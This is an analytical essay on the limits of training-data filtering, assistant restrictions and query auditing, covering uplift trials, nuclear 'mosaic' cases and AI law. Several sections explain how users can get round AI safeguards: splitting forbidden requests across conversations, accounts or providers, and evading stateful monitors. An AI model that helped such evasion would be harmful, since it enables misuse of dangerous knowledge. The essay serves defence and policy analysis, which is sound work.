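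An operator that runs the model on its own computers has more control, because outsiders can't fine-tune the model and the operator chooses its tools. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in the model's ability to use what it reads, because a company could keep sensitive biology in a separate library and connect it to the filtered model only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. Other users could still paste in their own text, so the company would also have to check their prompts.

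### Working out what is missing

Leaving material out can also fail without any outside help, if the remaining text contains traces of it. Some traces are leftovers that a better filter would catch. Rathi and Radford recall that the developers of GPT-2, an early language model, trained it on English documents, yet it picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them.

Other traces imply the missing fact without mentioning it. Suppose a filter removes every sentence that names the site of a secret meeting, but leaves one document that puts it 344 km from London and another that puts it 878 km from Berlin. Each distance alone places the meeting only somewhere on a circle. The two circles cross at two points, and since one is in the North Sea, the meeting was in Paris. In the notation used for the split secret, the filter has removed every explicit statement of S, but I(S;C) is still well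 above zero for the remaining corpus C.

A reader with both documents and a map can work this out. It was less obvious that a language model could do so during training, when it sees the documents separately among many others. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this with almost the same puzzle. They fine-tuned language models on distances between known cities and a place identified only by a code. When they then asked about the place without repeating the distances, a model could identify it as Paris without writing out any reasoning first. It could also use the answer in response to further questions. In another task, models trained only on the results of single coin tosses could say whether the coin was biased.

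The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and when the hidden pattern was complicated. The city task was also easier than rebuilding knowledge that a filter removed, because the models already knew a lot about Paris and only had to work out that the code referred to it. A model trained without any text about Paris would have had to infer from the distances that a city existed there.

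Later work has not settled whether this happens with dangerous knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved. One reader of O'Brien's 2025 summary argued that a model might work out the physics of a bomb from general science, even if the word "bomb" never appeared in its training data. The reader thought the only sure way to prevent this would be to remove the science or weaken the model's reasoning, either of which would make the model much less useful. The same reader conceded that models at the time were bad at working out missing knowledge this way. Models can now find long mathematical proofs, which weakens that concession, although designing a bomb also requires laboratory work.

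Image generators provide the clearest sign that harmless training data can combine into something harmful. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on collections containing different amounts of unsafe images, including violent, sexual and hateful ones. They gave each version 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to draw out unsafe images. The share of unsafe outputs was 26.4% when 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, and still 16.6% when none were. With ordinary prompts, only about 1% of the outputs were unsafe, regardless of how many unsafe images were in the training data.

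Unsafe images that the filter missed seem to explain only part of the rate. When Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that any of four automated judges flagged, about 15% of the collection, the rate fell only to 13.6%. The component that reads the prompt may also contribute, since it is a ready-made language model whose training data they hadn't filtered. Replacing it with one designed for safety lowered the rate to 9.6%. They attribute much of the rest to the generator's ability to combine things it has learned separately. For instance, a model that can draw a knife and a frightened face doesn't need to have seen a picture of an attack to draw one.

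Drawing an unsafe picture takes much less precision than writing a working set of instructions, so the experiment can't show how often a language model would reconstruct a procedure missing from its training data.

### Viruses missing from biological models

Developers of biological AI models rely heavily on leaving dangerous material out of training data. These models, which are usually open-weight, learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text, and scientists use them to predict what a gene or protein will do. Evo 2's developers trained it on genomes from across all forms of life but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting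 the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

Researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the missing genomes, and it improved at some tasks with potential for misuse. Users can therefore partly undo the omission. The result doesn't measure how much the omission had limited the model, because nobody had trained an otherwise identical Evo 2 on the full data for comparison.

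Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, made that comparison for protein models. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at predictions about viral proteins and about as good as the others on everything else. As with language models, the effect of filtering grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for other proteins.

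The protection was uneven, since most of the loss came from one family of viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80 in computing, even in the largest model. That excludes the cost of finding the data, most of which is public. The computing cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and they measured how well it predicted, not whether anyone could use it to cause harm.

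Their results also bear on whether a model can infer what a filter removed. When they left out only some families of viruses, the models did worse mainly on those families, so what the models had learned about other viruses didn't make up for the gap. Further training on permitted data recovered part of the loss, but the filtered model still did worse than an unfiltered one with the same extra training. For these models, at least, data on a particular family is hard to replace. Maiwald and colleagues find that encouraging because it means controlling access to the most sensitive data could work where filtering alone does not.

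## If every piece is already public, does assembling it add danger?

How much an AI helps readers with limited time and skill by assembling public facts depends on how hard the assembling is and how much work is left afterwards. An operator may see little point in keeping material from an AI if anyone can find it in a good library, on the view that readers could assemble it themselves. Several people tried assembling public facts by hand long before language models existed.

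### A bomb design from open literature

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, to design a nuclear weapon using only published sources. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment because American officials were wondering which country would be the next, or "Nth", to build a bomb. The project's aim, as quoted in Nautilus, was to see whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design.

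Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025) describe the rules. The physicists could use only unclassified material, and they could run calculations on the laboratory's computers. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, explained that the laboratory didn't want them to learn anything from "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

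The laboratory expected the work to take a year. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, Pipkorn left in 1966, and Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Nobody built the weapon, so experts could judge it only on paper. After the last briefing, Frank told the two men that the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

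According to the Nuclear Museum, F.S. Eby and L.S. Germain of Livermore wrote a critique for the same report, in which calculations with the laboratory's own programs gave results that differed from the designers' figures. Censors have removed so much of the critique that outsiders can't tell how much the difference mattered.

When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The three also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, unlike the wartime designers. A country would need much more than a design. According to the report, plants to make the nuclear material would cost about $60 million in the dollars of the time and take several hundred people to run.

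The Department of Energy still withholds the experiment's list of sources, although everything on it was public. That makes sense if the physicists spent much of their time finding the right publications, because the list would give a reader the results of their search. A system that only chooses approved passages could also give a reader the results of such a search.

### The hydrogen bomb article

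Howard Morland was a freelance writer with an economics degree who had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He spent six months figuring out for *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly, how a hydrogen bomb works. He used public sources, visited weapons plants and interviewed government employees, usually telling them who he was and why he was asking. He had no security clearance or access to classified documents, although someone may have let a secret slip.

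In February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy to check the technical details. Officials asked the editors to cut parts of it, the editors refused, and the government went to court. There it applied the mosaic theory to a private writer. It argued, in Judge Warren's (1979) summary in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, that it could censor even public information if, "drawn together, synthesized and collated", the information threatened immediate and irreparable harm.

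The editors replied that any diligent person could find what was in the article. One physicist swore that a competent colleague could derive it from an encyclopedia entry. But Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had written about the hydrogen bomb, swore that the public literature did not reveal the design in the manuscript.

Warren sided with Bethe. He found that some of the article's central concepts were not public, so the case isn't a pure example of assembly. But he also gave weight to the "human skills and expertise" Morland had needed, when working with the public parts, to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones and to guess well. Warren thought the article could save a medium-sized country from following false leads, though he didn't consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large and sophisticated industry. On 26 March he ordered the magazine not to publish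 the disputed parts, the first order of its kind in American history as far as he knew.

Warren wrote that public sources suggested several possible designs, but none correctly described the type that the United States used. Someone with a short list of candidates needs only a few bits of information to pick out the right one, and an assembled answer can supply them. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government had itself supplied some of this information by in effect confirming, in sworn statements, that Morland's design was substantially correct.

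A researcher then found a detailed report on hydrogen weapons, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the shelves of the Los Alamos library, but Warren refused to lift his order. In August, Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a letter to a senator describing a design he had worked out from public sources without seeing Morland's. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped the case because there was no longer a secret to protect, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court ruled on whether the government may suppress a combination of public facts.

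Two amateurs had each put together a design, though Hansen's was not as good as Morland's. Producing one was still not easy. George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had challenged his graduate students for years to produce a workable design, and none had succeeded. Rathjens sent Morland's draft to the government after asking the magazine not to print it.

### A map of cables

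Sean Gorman, a graduate student at George Mason University, mapped the fibre-optic cables that connect American businesses and laid them over a map of the industries they serve. *Dissertation Becomes Terrorist Treasure Map* (2003), which quotes a *Washington Post* story from that July, reports that his professor called the work "tedious and unimportant". Rappaport writes in *On the Map* that Gorman used only unclassified public information.

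Some officials wanted to keep Gorman's work from the public. Fox News quotes one at the Department of Homeland Security who called it "a cookbook of how to exploit the vulnerabilities of our nation's infrastructure". Richard Clarke, who had led the White House's work on cyberterrorism, told Gorman to hand it in for a grade and then burn it.

Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy, told WNYC Studios that the government could not classify the dissertation because it was private work and didn't concern nuclear weapons. He also doubted that the map added much danger, arguing that vulnerable targets are everywhere and a terrorist doesn't need a dissertation to find one.

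He was right about easy targets, but a map like Gorman's can show weaknesses that no single record contains. Suppose a bank leases lines from three companies so that it always has a backup. Each company's records show a sound cable. Only someone who maps all three routes together will notice that they run through the same tunnel, which the bank would want to know as much as an attacker would.

Gorman kept the more sensitive material for a separate report and published the rest. In 2006 he and two professors founded a mapping company, and the Department of Homeland Security became one of its main clients.

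### Skills that nobody writes down

Unlike a map of cables, which is ready to use, a bomb design still has to be turned into a bomb. Much of the skill needed for that may not be written down anywhere. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge, which they describe as "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams". In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compare it to riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of instructions. If they are right, a system that only reads can't assemble this knowledge, because no corpus contains it.

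Their best evidence is how long other countries took, even when they had good information to start from. These dates and details are from MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*:

| Country | Programme began | First test | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | A manual written from memory by scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
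| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known design to copy |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Some data that Soviet advisers left behind |

Soviet scientists set out to copy the American bomb, but the head of their project said they had to do "all the same calculations and experiments". Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still took several years to master it.

Even colleagues with full access to each other's secrets had trouble. Livermore opened in 1952 as the second American weapons laboratory, with everything Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests failed, and one left the device's tower standing. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Livermore was testing new designs, not copying old ones.

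One reply to the argument from tacit knowledge is that the dates depend on more than skill. The Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry in a country ruined by war, and Britain had fewer resources for making nuclear material. We can't tell from the table whether a missing skill or a missing factory delayed a programme. Another reply is that, although the American laboratories had failures, the first tests in other countries all seem to have succeeded. MacKenzie accepts this as evidence against the strongest version of his view.

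A lack of skill also delays a programme more than it prevents one. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, calls it a "show slower" because a determined country with enough time can learn by trial and error. Mackenzie and Spinardi also concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude nuclear device reasonably quickly.

Tacit skills can also be built into equipment or written into manuals over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but today anyone with a little training can buy a machine that does it.

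Language models may speed this up by turning scattered practical advice into answers about a particular problem. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. People usually learn troubleshooting by working in a lab. But a good answer helps only if the user can carry it out, and testing the model alone doesn't measure whether they can.

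### Trials with written plans

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a system than with the sources they would otherwise have. Researchers measure it by comparing the results of a group given an AI and the internet with those of a group given only the internet. Both groups can reach the same public material, so the difference measures how much the AI adds by finding, combining and explaining that material, together with anything it infers for itself.

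The first trials found little evidence of added danger. In January 2024 RAND, an American research institute, reported on small teams that had spent several weeks planning fictional biological attacks. Experts did not rate the plans written with help from 2023 language models significantly higher than those written with the internet alone.

OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 the same month. Half of its 100 participants were biologists with doctorates and half were students. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant, but each comparison group had only about 25 people, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

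Newer models made more difference. In its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The average score was 25% with the internet alone, 42% with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Claude Opus 4, each give or take 11 to 13 points. Anthropic had removed the models' usual safeguards for the trial, so the scores don't show how much help an ordinary customer would have received.

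Zhang, Knight and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the tests had scores from experts who used only the internet, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Scale Labs, which ran the study with academic partners, adds that the models' refusals didn't seem to keep participants from most of the relevant information.

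These tasks show that assembling and explaining public knowledge can help a great deal on paper, but not whether a novice could do the laboratory work.

### Trials in a laboratory

The most direct test so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues at the research group Active Site. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 sessions over eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that together resemble making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The commentary *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) counts this trial among the most rigorous experimental tests yet of fears about AI and biology.

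Very few people finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues report that four of the 77 people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With numbers this small, a standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points in favour of the internet group to about six in favour of the AI group.

The results for single tasks are a little more favourable to AI. On growing cells, for example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the AI group did better on 16 of 17 smaller parts of the work. The researchers pooled the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62,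 so the data fit anything from a modest handicap to a large benefit.

This partly supports MacKenzie and Spinardi. Even with help from the same generation of models that could outscore experts on written questions, most novices could not complete eight weeks of practical work. But someone with a good plan may already have laboratory training or hire people who have it. Because the trial recruited novices, it provides little evidence about trained people.

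This trial also tested models from mid-2025. Much stronger ones exist as of December 2026, and nobody can tell from the trial how much they would help in the lab. All these trials used general-purpose models. An assistant confined to approved documents would usually be less helpful, unless the documents contained what the user needed.

### When does information count as public?

Two American states have had to decide how the law should treat a model that repeats or rearranges public information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. One such risk is that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law excludes risks from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source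 other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). Developers therefore can't cite a rival's chatbot to show that the information was public.

The exception is easy to apply when a model repeats a paragraph from an encyclopedia, but harder when the model combines facts from twenty papers into one clear answer. The wording fits better with comparing the whole answer to what a person could find than with checking whether each fact was in print. By that standard, the assembled answer is not substantially similar to the twenty scattered papers. A developer could argue that the model revealed nothing new because every fact was already in print, but the word "form" would then be unnecessary, since lawmakers could simply have excluded public information.

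California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, excluded harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. An ordinary person probably could not have repeated the Nth Country Experiment, even though the physicists used only open literature. SB 53 replaces the ordinary-person standard with the test of form, so its exclusion depends less on who is looking than on whether the assembled answer already exists somewhere.

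Warren made much the same comparison in 1979, when he found that Morland's article offered a "more comprehensive, accurate, and detailed analysis" than anything in the public literature. The exception would not have covered the article if a model had written it. It also would not have covered Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's in 1985, the year before he published it.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with no such exception. That version covered serious harm that a developer's model had "caused or materially enabled", even if the information was also available elsewhere. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's definitions, so New York is likely to face the same question about form.

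SB 53 doesn't define "substantially similar", but uplift trials could give the phrase a practical meaning. If people do about as well with the internet alone as with the model, the developer has a good case that the information was already available in a similar form. That case would be hard to make if accuracy differed fourfold. A developer might also have a strong case for laboratory work but a weak one for written plans.

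## Which restrictions do put a limit on cumulative harm?

An operator who wants to limit what a reader can assemble has to consider all the answers that reader receives together. Database designers tried to do this with query auditing, in which a program records every question and answer. Before giving a new answer, the program checks whether that answer, combined with the earlier ones, would reveal something forbidden, and refuses if it would. In the payroll example, it would give the total salary of the 30 engineers but then refuse to give the total for the 29 men.

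### Refusals that give the answer away

Suppose three colleagues received bonuses of a, b and c thousand pounds, and the auditor must not let anyone learn a particular person's bonus. A user asks for the largest of the three, max(a, b, c), and gets 9. He then asks for max(a, b). If a or b is 9, the auditor can safely answer 9, because that doesn't reveal anyone's bonus. If both are smaller, the answer would reveal that c is 9, so the auditor refuses. But it refuses only in that case, so the refusal also reveals that c is 9.

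Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives an even worse case, credited to Kobbi Nissim. Three numbers add up to 15, and the auditor refuses to give the largest. If the largest were more than 5, giving it would not reveal which of the three it was, so the auditor would have no reason to refuse. The user can therefore conclude that all three numbers are 5.

A refusal can also reveal protected values when combined with a later answer. Suppose the numbers d1, d2 and d3 lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone work out any of them to within 1. It refuses to give d1 + d2, which shows that both numbers are very close to 0 or both are very close to 100. It then reveals that d2 + d3 is 50. This means d2 can't be close to 100, so d1 and d2 must be close to 0 and d3 close to 50. The auditor gave the second answer because it checked the new question only against its earlier answers, not against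 its refusal.

In *Simulatable auditing*, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed fixing this with a simulatable auditor, which decides whether to refuse using only the questions and its previous answers, never the secret data. The user has the same information and could predict every refusal, so a refusal reveals nothing new. For example, after answering that max(a, b, c) is 9, the auditor considers every set of bonuses consistent with that answer. For some of those sets, answering max(a, b) would reveal c, so the auditor refuses that question whatever the real bonuses are.

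The drawback is that the auditor also refuses when the answer would have been harmless. Once it has given the sum of three numbers, it can never give the largest, although doing so would reveal the numbers only if all three were equal. With yes-or-no data, a strict simulatable auditor would refuse every count, because any count might turn out to include everyone in the group and so reveal each person's answer. A more lenient auditor could refuse only when a revealing answer is likely enough, which means accepting some risk.

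*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes that the auditor instead work out everything each refusal reveals and account for it when checking later questions. Such an auditor would not have given d2 + d3.

An AI assistant can leak information in the same way. If it refuses a question only when its documents contain the dangerous answer, each refusal reveals that the answer is there. To avoid this, it would have to refuse the question whether or not the documents contain the answer.

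### A leakage budget for language models

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem for language models. A filter may see only one conversation at a time, so users can collect permitted answers in separate conversations and combine them into something the filter would have blocked. This works only if they know how to combine the answers. For example, a model that prints the alphabet supplies every letter needed for a dangerous text, but users learn nothing dangerous from it because they still don't know how to arrange the letters.

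Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, showed experimentally that a user could assemble harmful answers from permitted ones. They also proposed a way of measuring how much a set of replies contributes. Write p for a reader's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before the replies, and p′ for their confidence afterwards. The leakage is

p′ × log₂(p′ / p).

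The logarithm alone would give 3.17 bits both for a rise from 10% to 90% and for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, since confidence grows ninefold in each case. Multiplying by p′ gives 2.85 bits for the first rise and 0.03 for the second, after which the reader still has almost no idea of the answer.

To set a budget, Glukhov and colleagues average the leakage over all the replies a model might give. They count only confidence in forbidden answers, so a reader who becomes sure of a harmless wrong answer uses up none of the budget. Suppose a safeguard keeps the average leakage of any single reply to at most ε, whatever the question. They prove that k replies then leak at most

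kε + D.

The first term is a simple sum, as in basic composition for differential privacy. D measures how much the replies depend on one another in ways that the forbidden answer doesn't explain.

The split secret shows why the bound needs D. Each of the two strings leaks nothing by itself, so ε and kε are both 0. But someone who knows the secret and sees one string can work out the other, so the strings share four bits of information that the secret doesn't explain. D is therefore 4, the size of the whole secret. D is zero if the forbidden answer determines the replies, or if the replies are unrelated once the answer is known. It is hard to see how an operator could calculate D for a real assistant. The theorem also assumes that the questions are fixed in advance, while a real user can choose each question after reading the last reply.

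Glukhov and colleagues propose a safeguard that sometimes withholds a reply at random. It gives the model's reply with probability t and otherwise returns a blank, where t is ε divided by the most that an unrestricted reply could leak on average, capped at 1. A blank reveals nothing because chance alone decides when the user gets one, whereas the auditor's refusals depended on the data.

Suppose an operator allows a total leak of 1 bit per user over 1,000 questions and D is zero. That leaves 0.001 bits per question. If a reply could leak 0.1 bits, the safeguard can give it at most one time in a hundred. A user who asks all 1,000 questions gets about ten replies, which leak about 1 bit in total. An honest user who needs one particular reply would have to ask for it 100 times on average. The limit also holds only on average, so about one user in 300 would get at least twenty replies.

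### What the budget costs honest users

Glukhov and colleagues prove that random withholding multiplies an assistant's usefulness by t, assuming that blanks are worthless. The assistant in the example would lose 99% of its usefulness.

A cleverer safeguard might do better, but they also prove a limit that applies to any safeguard with the same ε. What an honest user can learn about their own question from one reply is at most the sum of three amounts:

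1. ε itself
2. the uncertainty about the honest question that would remain if the user knew the forbidden answer
3. whatever the reply reveals about permitted answers to the forbidden question.

If the honest question is unrelated to the forbidden one, the second amount is large and the limit hardly matters. But a doctor treating a poisoning may need to know exactly what a poisoner wants to know. The second amount is then zero, and the doctor learns at most ε unless the reply can reveal something permitted on the subject.

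*SNEAK* (2026) measured a similar trade-off in a game where the player writes a message that should help an ally identify a secret without letting an outsider infer it. The language models' messages usually helped the ally but also leaked a lot, and vaguer messages leaked less but helped less. People's messages helped the ally as much as the models' did and leaked substantially less. So current models leak partly because they lack skill, and better ones might leak less without becoming less useful. But the ally and the outsider in the game are different people, while an assistant often can't tell whether the person asking is a doctor or a poisoner.

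### What a budget assumes

The operator must first specify what readers may not learn. This is easy for a patient's diagnosis or an alarm code. For dangerous know-how, the operator would have to list the forbidden questions and every harmful answer, including methods nobody has thought of. The operator must also decide which prior beliefs to allow for, because a reply may reveal far more to someone who already has most of the answer. Differential privacy requires no assumption about what readers already believe.

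Like Shannon's theory, the theorem doesn't account for the work of drawing conclusions, so a reply that only connects facts the reader already has counts as leaking nothing. Glukhov and colleagues' experiments avoid this problem because they measure how much the replies changed an actual language model's beliefs.

Finally, a budget in bits limits harm only if harm grows with the number of bits, but a short hint can be all a reader lacks. By Glukhov and colleagues' measure, leaking 1 bit can raise a reader's confidence in one of 1,000 options from 0.1% to about 14%.

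### Pooling answers

A limit on each user doesn't limit what a group can learn. If fifty accounts each have a budget of 1 bit, together they can collect 50 bits, plus whatever D adds, whether the accounts belong to fifty people or one.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that checks on single prompts often missed misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests. Defences that considered a user's whole history showed more promise. But they rely on each user keeping the same account, and the researchers acknowledge that people may switch accounts.

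A provider can also look for patterns across accounts. In a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, attackers used Claude against about thirty targets and divided the work into tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic discovered the misuse by connecting evidence from separate sessions. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor they built to do this automatically while users are working. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups similar requests from different accounts. If a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reviews its requests together to determine whether they belong to one attack.

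They tested the monitor on simulated cyberattacks hidden among harmless conversations. With 100 times as much harmless traffic as attack traffic, it caught 65.8% of the attacks, while a standard monitor that read each conversation separately caught 55%. Both wrongly refused something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would interrupt 14,700 of them. With only ten times as much harmless traffic, the new monitor caught more than 80% of the attacks, at a false alarm rate of 2 to 3%.

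Its advantage over the standard monitor shrank as harmless traffic grew, and Brown and colleagues say it does not solve the problem. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) is more sceptical. It points out that honest users often send similar requests too, so a monitor that finds a group of similar requests must also judge whether the group is harmful.

This kind of monitoring makes a provider more likely to catch an attack, but it sets no upper limit on how much an undetected group can collect. It also covers only the provider's own records. If a reader gets one half of a split secret from one company's assistant and the other half from another's, neither company will see anything wrong in its logs. A model that people run on their own computers may keep no logs.

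### Comparing the practical measures

An operator who can't calculate a leakage budget can still choose among simpler measures. They limit different things:

| Measure | What it limits | What can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow subject | What any number of answers can reveal | Knowledge in the language model or from elsewhere |
| A cap on questions | How much one account can collect | Several accounts or providers, or a short secret |
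| Review of the whole collection | Combinations that reviewers can find | Combinations they miss, or that need outside material |
| Verified users | Who can ask, and with how many accounts | An approved user who misuses or shares the answers |
| Withholding key items | Results that depend on those items | Another route, or a copy published elsewhere |

Narrowing the subject is the only one of these measures whose limit doesn't weaken as people ask more questions. The museum guide's guarantee still holds if a thousand visitors pool their answers. Glukhov and colleagues (2023) describe a strict way to do this. An email assistant, for example, might be allowed to describe incoming messages only by choosing from a short list of approved templates, such as a meeting request with blanks for the name and time. Reviewers can check every template, but the assistant can't say anything its designers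 didn't foresee.

A short list also makes it more practical to review the collection as a whole instead of checking each smaller combination separately. Glukhov and colleagues warn that the number of combinations can be immense. Reviewers would still have to anticipate what a clever reader could infer and what else that reader knows, and repeat the review whenever someone added a document.

How much protection a cap provides depends on what users see. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tested several kinds of attack on seven language models. The attacks needed about a thousand questions when users saw only the answers, about a hundred when users also saw the scores the model gave to possible next words, and a few dozen when users saw its full reasoning. A cap of 200 questions might therefore stop an attack on an assistant that shows only its answers, but not on one that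 also shows these scores or its full reasoning.

Users can also do preparatory work where the cap doesn't apply. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) considers someone who wants to use an assistant's harmless answers to infer a secret in its instructions or documents. If the assistant runs on a public model, that person can study the model beforehand, and the assistant's operator sees only the few questions they ask afterward.

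Verifying users makes a cap harder to avoid, because a person can no longer easily open many accounts. It also lets an operator give doctors access to material that it withholds from everyone else, which reduces the trade-off between safety and usefulness. But it takes away users' anonymity and shuts out honest people who can't prove their credentials.

Withholding a key item can be the measure that takes the least from honest users. Removing either half of the split secret reduces what the corpus reveals about it from four bits to none, and honest users lose only a string of random digits. Withholding works best when every route to the dangerous result requires the same item. If there are three independent routes, the operator has to know all of them and withhold something from each. Honest users lose much more when the item is one they need often, such as a standard laboratory method.

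### Is a partial limit worth having?

All of these measures, except limiting the AI to a narrow subject, can fail against a group with enough time, accounts and outside sources. The case for using them anyway is that they make misuse slower and more expensive. Glukhov and colleagues, who proved that budgets reduce usefulness, argued in 2023 that providers should treat misuse as a computer security problem. In that field, people often have to manage threats they can't eliminate, usually with tools such as access controls and user monitoring.

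Detecting an attack earlier helps only if someone can use the extra time. Brown and colleagues' monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than the standard one. A provider that notices a cyberattack before its most damaging stage can cut off the accounts and warn the target. But if someone is collecting a set of instructions, cutting off the account after they get the last piece doesn't help, because the provider can't take the answers back.

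The extra effort and delay also stop some people and not others. Someone acting on impulse may give up if they have to prove their identity and wait a week for more questions. But a well-funded group can recruit people with genuine credentials and divide the questions among them.
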